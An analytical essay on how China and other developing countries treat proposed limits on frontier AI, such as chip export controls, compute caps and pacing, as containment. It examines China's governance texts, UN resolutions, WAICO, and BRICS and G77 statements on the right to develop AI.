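# AI restraint as containment: how China and developing countries invoke the right to develop AI

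## What is being limited, who is behind, and what a right to develop means

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI developers to slow down so that safety work could keep pace with what their systems can do. In it he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, answered the next day that the essay was a veiled call to "contain" China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

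When a government or company that leads in AI proposes limits on the most capable systems, governments that are behind often reply that the limits would keep them behind. This reply combines two claims. The first, the containment reading, is that the leaders intend such limits to keep trailing states behind, or that the limits have this effect regardless of intent. The second, the development-rights claim, is that every country has a right to build and use AI for its own growth, and that any limit must respect this right. Either claim could be true without the other, since a well-meant safety rule might deny a poor country something it has a right to, while a rule designed to hold back a rival might violate no right.

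### What frontier AI takes to build

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so the term refers to different systems each year. Developers train such a model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations over text, code and other material until the model predicts that material well, and then refining it on tasks. This takes specialised chips, electricity to run them, data, and people who know how to do it.

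Engineers call the computing power "compute" and measure a training run by its total number of operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. It estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 24 times as many, but marks the Grok 4 estimate as speculative.

Chips get most of the political attention because a government can withhold them. Researchers move between countries and data is easy to copy, whereas an advanced chip is a physical object that very few companies can make. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a stake in the question.

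### Kinds of restraint

Restraint means any limit on building frontier AI, whether one government imposes it or several agree on it. Proposals for restraint differ in what they limit and whose consent they need.

| Kind of restraint | What it limits | Who can put it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export control | Sales abroad of listed chips and chipmaking machines without a licence | The exporting state, alone or with allied suppliers |
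| Compute limit | Operations in a single training run, or the total stock of chips | A state for its own companies; an agreement for everyone |
| Safety test | Further training or release, until a model passes | A company for itself, a state for its companies, or an agreement |
| Pause | All training above a set level, for a set time | As for safety tests |
| Capability ceiling | What a model can do, however its makers built it | A state for its own companies; an agreement for everyone |

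The best-known call for a pause dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Amodei now proposes "pacing", in which training continues but companies take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

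Of the kinds in the table, only an export control restricts a foreign country without its consent. Restrictions on access to finished models work the same way. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) records that on 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But China would have to sign any compute limit or ceiling that binds it, and the United States would presumably have to accept the same limit in return.

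The two sides of the dispute often conflate limits imposed on China with proposed agreements that would include it, which is partly understandable because Amodei's essay contains both. His plan has three steps. In the first, Anthropic alone admits outside evaluators; in the second, companies in democratic countries act together; and in the third, they coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that proves possible. Only the third step involves an agreement with China. In the same essay, Amodei also asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and he presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead.

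The safety and containment arguments for limiting AI also share an origin. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces today's US export controls on AI partly to "compute governance", the school of thought that sees controlling computing power as the most practical way to control AI as a whole. That approach can serve both people worried about accidents and people worried about China. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would consist of if Washington sought it from China while restricting Chinese access to compute.

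The distinction between an agreed limit and an export control matters because an agreed limit can fall hardest on the leader. Suppose every country had accepted a cap of 10²⁵ operations per training run. By Epoch AI's estimates, the cap would have ruled out GPT-4 in 2023 and Grok 4 in 2025, but allowed two of the stronger Chinese models of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which each took about 4 × 10²⁴. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁵, would have exceeded the cap. An export control, by contrast, costs the exporter some sales but doesn't limit the exporter's own training. A Chinese critic could fairly answer that even an equal cap freezes the existing distribution of chips and experience, but that complaint requires different evidence from the one about export controls.

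### How far behind, at the end of 2026

A trailing state is one whose best models or access to compute are behind the leader's. The leader is the United States, and every other country trails it in at least one of these ways.

China is second to the United States in AI. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines many test scores into one index of model quality. On 8 December 2026 the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points and ranked twelfth. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was 18 points ahead, and three American companies held the first ten places, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Chinese models had also lost much of their price advantage. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 42 at $5.08.

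In January the gap had been 4 points. Huxiu gives two reasons why it widened. The index's fifth version puts more weight on unpublished questions and on agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to do a complex job, and this exposed Chinese weaknesses in research and software engineering. American companies also released new models quickly. In a little over a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. This recent widening therefore reflects better American models. It is less clear how much of the earlier widening, from 4 points to 12, came from the harder test.

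Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones varied widely in 2026. In April the Stanford AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart (Caixin Global, 2026). In the same month the US government's testing centre judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The two findings are compatible, since a small difference in score can represent many months of work. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that an American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. However, a joint British and American test, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest frontier models in cyber capability.

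The disagreement over the size of the gap continued into the autumn. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile" in an interview with Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, still put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

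On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. China seems to be months rather than years behind, with the gap growing again at the end of 2026.

Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American laboratory has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300 chips, a recent Nvidia design, or more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. DeepSeek would then have the equivalent of at most 50,000. To be months behind with so much less compute, Chinese developers must have got a great deal out of limited hardware, had help, or both. In 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking came within about two and a half points of Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

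*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), divides Chinese AI capability into a home-grown part, made of domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If the second part is large, a slowdown in America would slow China as well, and today's gap is a poor guide to the gap under restraint. Policy can also change the size of the gap. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off smuggling and distillation.

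China's shortage is specifically of advanced chips, and it hardly trails in other inputs. Caixin Global, citing the Stanford index, reports that the United States produced 50 leading models to China's 30 and attracted $285.9 billion in private investment, but that China led in publications. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that China holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents, against 14.2 per cent for the United States. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

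For most other countries the shortage is general. India has many engineers, and Okolo and Raji single it out as a country building significant AI capability, with Bangalore among the emerging AI hubs. But it has no model among the ten best and no developer that leads the field as the American and Chinese ones do. Countries further behind face more basic obstacles. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries and 37 per cent in Africa use the internet, against a world average of 67 per cent. Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. Okolo and Raji also cite a forecast that training one leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027, and describe how researchers from poorer countries leave for firms that can pay them. Data on local languages and conditions is also scarce, so models represent them badly.

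A country that cannot afford to train a frontier model can still use good AI. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Epoch AI estimates that in the first months of 2026 the best of these open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. A cap on frontier training would forbid something such a country could not afford anyway, while a ban on chip sales or an end to open-weight releases would affect it immediately.

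### Containment

The word "containment" comes from the American diplomat George Kennan. In a 1947 article in *Foreign Affairs*, signed only "X", he recommended a "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". He argued that the United States should block Soviet expansion and wait for the system to soften or break up from within, rather than fight the Soviet Union or accommodate it. The Truman administration turned the idea into alliances and military spending, on a scale that Kennan later criticised.

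Containment included restrictions on technology from early on. From 1950 the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo on strategic goods through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). For several years in the 1950s they applied a stricter list to China than to the Soviet Union. Chinese officials and newspapers have this precedent in mind when they call chip controls a Cold War method.

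Kennan wanted to stop a state from extending its power abroad, but in current Chinese usage the word for containment, *ezhi*, also covers attempts to hold back China's own growth. Xi Jinping used it in that sense in March 2023, when he accused Western countries of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times report, reports that Chinese experts apply the word both to the American executives who want to slow AI down and to the American officials who refuse to. If both positions count as containment, the word describes a motive that the speaker attributes to Americans in general, and it could be applied to almost any proposal.

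### The right to development

The Senegalese jurist Kéba M'Baye proposed a right to development in 1972, when newly independent states were pressing for better terms in the world economy. On 4 December 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against, and Britain, West Germany and Japan were among those that abstained.

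Article 1 makes development an inalienable human right of "every human person and all peoples". States mainly have duties. Under Article 3, they have the primary responsibility for creating national and international conditions in which people can enjoy the right, and they must cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development". Article 2 gives states one right, to make national development policy, but requires them to aim that policy at the well-being of the whole population. A Kenyan, for example, holds the right to development first against the government of Kenya, and more loosely against other governments.

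The claim that a *state* has a right to frontier AI therefore goes beyond the text of the Declaration. Defenders can cite the reference to "peoples" and the duty to remove obstacles, since chip controls can easily be described as obstacles. But the Declaration doesn't grant access to any particular technology, and it contains no test for weighing one country's development against another's security.

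The UN General Assembly's declaration on the right to development is a recommendation, which may carry political weight but creates no treaty obligation. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, of 1981, contains a binding right to development, but only for the African states that have joined it. In 2023 the UN Human Rights Council sent the General Assembly a draft covenant that would make the right binding on the covenant's parties.

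The United States joined the consensus at the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, which reaffirmed the right to development as universal and inalienable. But US delegations have continued to object that human rights belong to individuals and that this right has no agreed meaning.

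## China's official case: equal rights to develop AI and no exclusive blocs

Chinese officials base their case on the equality of states, and none of China's main statements on AI governance cites the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development. The right they assert belongs to countries, so the American objection that human rights belong to individuals does little to weaken their claim. They also complain about how some countries treat others.

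The basic text is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China. It has a short preamble and eleven proposals.

### The 2023 Initiative, clause by clause

In the fourth proposal, China calls for every country to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of its size, strength or social system. "Social system" covers differences such as that between a one-party state and a democracy, so on this view a government's politics can't be a reason to deny it the technology. China also calls on countries to share their knowledge of AI and make AI technologies open source.

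China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI. This description fits the 2023 arrangement in which Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking machines, though the Initiative names no country. China also opposes barriers and supply-chain disruption that result from "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". A technological monopoly could be a company without a serious rival or a country that controls one step of production. "Unilateral coercive measures" is a UN term for economic pressure that one state applies to another without the Security Council's authority. Cuba and other countries under American sanctions have used the term for decades. Chinese officials who apply it to chips are treating an export licence requirement as the same kind of measure as a trade embargo.

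As worded, these objections would not apply to a limit on AI that China had signed, which would be neither unilateral nor coercive, or to a group that any country could join, which would not be exclusive.

Three other proposals add to China's political case. In the second, China asks suppliers of AI to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and opposes the use of AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". This would protect a government's control over AI at home as well as its access to AI from abroad. In the ninth, China wants countries to decide by consensus and proceed gradually. The consensus requirement would in practice let any participant hold up a rule. In the eleventh, China asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries", help and a greater say for developing countries, and discussions at the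 UN about an international institution to govern AI.

The Initiative also contains safety clauses, which accounts of it often leave out. The preamble acknowledges "unpredictable risks" and gives development and security equal weight. In the fifth proposal, China supports a testing and assessment system that sorts AI by level of risk, with different management for each level. Under the same proposal, developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable, ensure that others can review, monitor and trace them, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In the third proposal, China addresses misuse by terrorists and organised criminals and asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI. The remaining proposals cover privacy, discrimination, ethics reviews, AI's contribution to sustainable development, and technology for governing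 AI.

China has endorsed two things that supporters of restraint also want: testing that becomes stricter as risk rises, and human control over AI. But the Initiative sets no level of risk at which a developer has to stop, makes no institution responsible for testing, and provides no way for one country to check another's compliance. Either a mandatory test before release or a voluntary checklist would be consistent with the fifth proposal. Read literally, the requirement that humans "always" have control would rule out any system that its developers could not control, in any country, but China didn't draw that conclusion in the Initiative.

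### How the wording changed

The next major text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), was much milder. The World AI Conference in Shanghai published it on 26 July. The plan has thirteen points but doesn't state that countries have a right to AI, and it omits the earlier references to exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures. Its nearest equivalent to those references is in the second point, which lists working to "reduce and remove technology barriers" among ways of encouraging innovation.

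The forum may explain the change. China wrote the Initiative alone, but the plan came out of a conference with foreign delegations, which was a reason to avoid naming offences. In a speech at the Shanghai meeting, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu thanked "all countries" for contributing to the plan's adoption (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu*, 2025).

The Action Plan is more specific about safety than the Initiative. Its tenth point adds timely risk assessment, sharing of information about threats, emergency response, secure development standards and better management of training data. Its twelfth point includes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. Human control appears only as the general aim of "controllability". In the fifth point, on open-source software, China and the other participants call for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources.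 This qualification weakens the case against all technology barriers because it implies that some technology is sensitive and that countries may restrict it, which is also the premise of American export controls. The disagreement is then over which technology is sensitive and who decides.

Two months later, China made two quite different statements in New York in the same week. On 23 September it proposed the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), a programme of five campaigns to spread AI through public services, science, industry, culture and education. It contains almost nothing about blocs or controls beyond a line on keeping supply chains stable. On 25 September Ma addressed a UN meeting that launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states. In the New York speech (2025), Ma said that all countries, regardless of size, strength or wealth, "have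 the right to AI development", and that governing AI must not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". "Wealth" had replaced "social system" in the list, which shifted the emphasis from countries with unusual politics to poor countries.

Ma also said, as the Initiative had not, that states should "resist the overstretching of the national security concept" and stop AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony". China had attacked America's one-sided use of economic pressure in 2023, and in New York Ma attacked the national security reason Washington gives for it. The speech contained nothing about testing, risk or human control.

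China continued to use the language of the 2023 Initiative alongside the milder Action Plan. Its written contribution that November to a UN commission on science and technology opened with the Initiative's text (China, 2025). Chinese officials had several versions available for different audiences.

Xi's keynote at the next Shanghai conference, on 17 July 2026, combined the two strands. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the next sentence, he asked countries to oppose overstretching national security in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He later called for constantly refining measures "to forestall loss of control". The speech does not explicitly assert a right to develop AI or mention monopolies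 or coercive measures. Xi instead made that complaint through a metaphor, saying that AI development should be a symphony and not "a solo performance by a single country".

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, identified this as Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI. In *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, Arcesati cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati was not sure that China's leaders shared AI safety researchers' worry about systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

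| Theme | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Ma at the UN, September 2025 | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to AI | Equal rights to develop and use it | Absent; support for AI that suits national conditions | "The right to AI development" | Absent; a warning against "new historical injustice" |
| Blocs | Opposes ideological lines and exclusive groups | Absent | Wealthy nations must not govern AI alone | No "solo performance" by one country |
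| Trade barriers | Opposes monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" | AI must not be "an instrument of hegemony" | Absent |
| National security as a pretext | Absent | Absent | Resist overstretching the concept | Oppose overstretching it, and putting one country's security first |
| Testing and risk | Testing and management by level of risk | Testing system, threat information, emergency response | Absent | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response |
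| Human control | Always | "Controllability" as an aim | Absent | Always; measures against loss of control |

Between 2023 and 2026, the safety language became more concrete and the named offences mostly disappeared from Xi's version, while the objection to security as a justification grew. That objection is weak in one respect, because neither Ma nor Xi offered a test for telling an overstretched idea of national security from a proper one, and China's own "non-sensitive" qualification assumes that a proper one exists.

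### What the UN agreed to in resolution 78/311

China's strongest evidence that other countries share its view is a resolution it sponsored, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 without a vote, meaning that no member state asked for one. More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution and the United States supported it, according to Lederer (2024) in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. Like the 1986 Declaration, the resolution is not binding.

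Most of the requests in UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), concern help for developing countries. The Assembly "encourages" developed countries, and developing countries able to do so, to do more training, joint research and technical assistance, and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". That condition leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse. China could both receive and provide this help, since it calls itself a developing country but plainly has AI expertise to offer.

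The Assembly uses the firmer verb "calls upon" for other requests. Member states should address structural impediments and "lift obstacles" so that more people can get online, for instance by widening access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills. The international community should provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. UN agencies should offer tailored help within their existing budgets, and development banks and regional bodies should strengthen their own programmes. The Assembly encourages all member states to include AI in their national development plans, and developing countries in particular to use the available assistance. It asks the Secretary-General for a report on the challenges that developing countries face. The resolution sets no funding amount and no target for access to chips or data centres.

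To get consensus on the resolution, China gave up, or did not seek, some of the Initiative's language. The Initiative gives countries "equal rights" to develop and use AI, whereas the resolution states that they "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using it, "while respecting intellectual property rights". An opportunity is weaker than a right, and the reference to intellectual property protects the companies that own the leading models. The resolution also omits the Initiative's references to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures.

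The text also does not explicitly mention export controls, chips or computing power. A Chinese diplomat could point to three passages as indirect criticism: the call to lift obstacles, the call for a non-discriminatory business environment, and a line in the preamble expressing concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, used the second passage on the day the text was adopted without a vote. He told reporters that a proposed US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing did not foster an inclusive business environment, and asked Washington to lift its sanctions, as Lederer reported. The United States had supported the same words ten days after proposing the rule, so it presumably read them differently. Both readings are possible because the text does not define discrimination.

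The resolution is also limited to the non-military domain and "does not touch" military AI, which is central to much of the dispute. The same chips can train civilian and military models, and Washington defends its chip controls chiefly on military grounds. A government could therefore accept every paragraph about development and still maintain that its controls fall outside the resolution.

The resolution also leaves open whether frontier AI should be limited. The Assembly wants AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" from design to decommissioning, but the text sets no compute or capability threshold, requires no tests and imposes no pause. It does not entitle countries to train the most capable models, and it would not prevent a treaty that capped them.

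That safety formula came from an earlier, American-led resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024 with China among its 123 co-sponsors. In it, the Assembly asked countries to protect personal data, safeguard human rights and monitor AI for risks. Fu called the American text "more general" and the Chinese one a resolution about capacity-building, and described the two as complementary. Both deal with civilian AI and neither is binding. The March resolution is mainly about what makes an AI system trustworthy, while the July one is mainly about which countries get to share in AI. The two adoptions show wide agreement that poorer countries need help with AI. They don't show that most countries regard American chip controls as wrong, because the Assembly didn't put that question to them.

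### WAICO

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, responded to exclusive groups by proposing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which any country may join. In his Shanghai speech that month, Ma gave it three goals. First, it would connect suppliers of AI with countries that need it and break down barriers to the movement of "production factors". Second, it would help developing countries build their skills and carry out resolution 78/311. Third, it would coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards until a widely accepted framework emerged.

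Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai that aims to guide AI's development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The Asian signatories included Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos.

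Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, and officials still spoke of bringing the organisation into operation, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

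The agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. The most informative account of its powers is Sun and Zhou (2026), *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for Xinhua, China's state news agency. They describe a "platform" for exchange and cooperation with three areas of work: capacity-building, which has priority; matching supply with demand, including shared open-source projects; and support for the UN's role in governing AI. Joining will not affect a member's dealings with other partners or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development. The founding aims include safety, but this account mentions no power to inspect laboratories, license models or require tests. WAICO therefore couldn't administer a limit on frontier AI in its present form, which is presumably part of its appeal to developing countries that fear such limits.

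At the launch, Xi announced that China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. It will also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system called MAZU. The training places come to about 1,000 a year, or roughly 26 for each of WAICO's 38 members if only they shared them. This aid is useful but small compared with the shortage of chips, data centres and capital that keeps most countries from building advanced models, and Xi did not promise any specific amount of computing power.

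The United States and its main allies did not join China's organisation. Neither did India, according to God of Prompt, an AI newsletter, which pointed out that India held the BRICS presidency that year and that several other BRICS members had not signed either. The 38 members make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, and far more countries sponsored China's resolution than joined its organisation. Sponsoring a resolution requires almost nothing of a country, but signing a treaty takes time and might displease the United States, so some of the missing countries may still join.

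Opinions differ on what the organisation is for. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the launch, welcomed WAICO as a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to move developing countries onto Chinese AI products. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such bodies, because American frontier models are too expensive for many countries and Western institutions gave them little say, but she wants to see a broader range of members before calling it a success. The two descriptions could both be accurate, because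 a supplier that helps its customers build data centres and train engineers benefits them while gaining influence over them.

### The argument in premises

No single Chinese document sets the case out step by step. Assembled from all of them, in its strongest form, it runs like this:

1. AI is a general source of growth, as the steam engine and electricity were, so a country that loses access to it falls behind in everything else.
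2. States are equal, so each has the same right to develop and use AI.
3. One country's security does not justify reducing the security or the development of another.
4. Rules for AI are legitimate only if all countries can take part in making them and the same rules apply to all.
5. Chip controls, investment bans and closed groups of suppliers hold some countries back for the sake of others' security, and the countries they hold back had no part in making them.

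*Conclusion:* such measures are illegitimate. States should lift them, govern AI through the UN, and help the countries that are behind.

Premise 5 covers only unilateral controls and supplier groups, so it does not apply to an agreed limit. Premise 3 is also an objection to controls, because a limit that made every country safer would not put one country's security above another's. Premise 3 would count against an agreement only if the benefits went mainly to the country leading in AI.

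Premise 4 is an argument against controls, but it also sets conditions for an agreement. A capability ceiling that states negotiated at the UN, with developing countries taking part, would meet those conditions. A ceiling that American companies designed, or that Washington and Beijing settled between themselves and then urged on everyone else, would not. The official case could therefore embarrass China if it made such a deal with the United States and wanted other countries to comply.

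Only the first two premises would also count against an agreed limit. If AI drives growth, any limit on frontier AI reduces growth, and if every country has a right to develop AI, any limit narrows that right. However, both effects would apply to the leader too, so by themselves these premises support only a general objection to restraint, which a serious enough danger could outweigh. They become a specific objection from trailing states only with a further premise, that the limit would preserve the leader's advantage. The Chinese documents do not contain this premise. They object to obstruction by other countries and do not discuss what would happen under a cap that applied to everyone.

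The argument also depends on what kind of right premise 2 describes. It could be a freedom, meaning that no one may forbid a country to build AI. An American refusal to sell chips would not violate that freedom, because refusing to supply a country does not forbid it to build. A binding cap on training would restrict the freedom directly, although a state that signed the cap would have consented to the restriction. The right could instead be a claim to supplies, meaning that countries with chips must not withhold them. Export controls would violate that right, but it is a far larger demand, and the nearest thing to it that the General Assembly has accepted is technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". The case against the chip controls is strongest between these two readings. Besides declining to sell its own goods, the United States restricts what companies in other countries may sell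 to China if their products depend on American technology. That resembles obstruction more than a simple refusal to sell, and the Initiative's phrase about obstructing other countries fits it well.

In the Initiative's eleventh proposal, China asks for both equal rules and equal opportunities, which complicates agreed limits on AI. A cap of 10²⁵ operations per training run would be an equal rule, but it is doubtful that it would give equal opportunities, because the leading American companies could still use their extra chips to run more copies of permitted models. A Chinese negotiator could cite equal opportunities to refuse the cap, or cite equal rules and the commitment to human control to accept it.

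## What other developing countries ask for: access, a voice and room to grow

China presents its case as one that developing countries share. Those countries mostly speak about AI through groups, so the best evidence of what they want is in texts that many governments have agreed on. BRICS is a group of eleven emerging economies, including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members and speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". The African Union has 55 member countries. China takes part in BRICS and the Group of 77, so it had the chance to write its own complaints into their texts.

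Governments in these groups constantly say that they lack access to compute and models, and that they have no seat in the bodies where others write the rules. It is much harder to find them claiming that nobody should limit frontier AI at all, which is the claim that would matter most to a pause or a compute cap.

### Access to compute, models and money

At their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, the leaders of BRICS declared in a statement on AI governance that all countries, at any stage of development, have the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". One of the statement's headings makes "the Right to Development" central to AI governance, a phrase missing from China's own main statements. Under it, the leaders say they want to be free to write their own regulations, build up research, protect data, train people and keep citizens safe from AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio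 Lula da Silva, told the summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", as D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are BRICS partners but not full members, also endorsed the statement, according to D'Auria.

The leaders asked for cooperation to ease access to "AI technology and critical components" and to remove barriers to finance. "Critical components" presumably includes chips. If so, this request is the closest the leaders came in the statement to objecting to export controls, though they named no country or control. They also encouraged open-source development, and Cardoso (2025) put that request first in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, a report for Brazil's public news agency. Like resolution 78/311, the statement covers only non-military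 AI.

BRICS repeated the request for access in 2026. In May its foreign ministers called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). Its leaders then adopted a declaration in New Delhi that recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to People's Daily's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). They adopted it on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay on pacing, so it can't be a reply to him. In October members of BRICS parliaments backed fair access to AI for the Global South, a political name for developing countries, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

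The Group of 77 (2026) made more detailed requests in Geneva in July, at the first meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the group, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group asked for capacity-building that goes beyond one-off training and strengthens universities, research centres and regulators. It also asked for new voluntary financing, better coordination among UN bodies, and a Dialogue that connects countries with practical help. In a statement of 13 May, the Group of 77 (2026) had asked for technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", which goes further than the "mutually agreed" terms of resolution 78/311.

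The shortage behind these requests is real, though the available figures measure it imperfectly. The United States has almost half of the world's data centres, but that count includes buildings full of ordinary web servers, so it is a rough guide to who has AI chips. The Group of 77 says the UN's new scientific panel on AI found in its first preliminary report that computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise remain highly concentrated. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of the hundreds of billions of dollars in private AI investment, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

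At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund for infrastructure and young companies, according to Okolo and Raji. The proposed fund for the whole continent is about a fifth of the private investment that the Stanford AI Index counted for American AI.

Most of these requests are compatible with a limit on frontier AI. A government could get a national data centre, subsidised training and open-source models under a cap of 10²⁵ operations per training run. The conflict would be over enforcement, because policing a worldwide cap requires knowing where large numbers of chips are, and the obvious way to find out is to license or track their sale. A country that wants easier access to critical components could object to that even if it did not intend to train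 a frontier model.

### A seat where the rules are written

Developing countries also complain that others draft the rules. The Group of 77 argued in Geneva that AI governance "cannot succeed if it is shaped only by" the most technologically capable. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries set up, went further. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) calls discussions legitimate only if the Global South has an "equal voice" in them. The centre also wants governments to treat the data that trains AI as a sovereign resource, which would give poorer countries something to bargain with.

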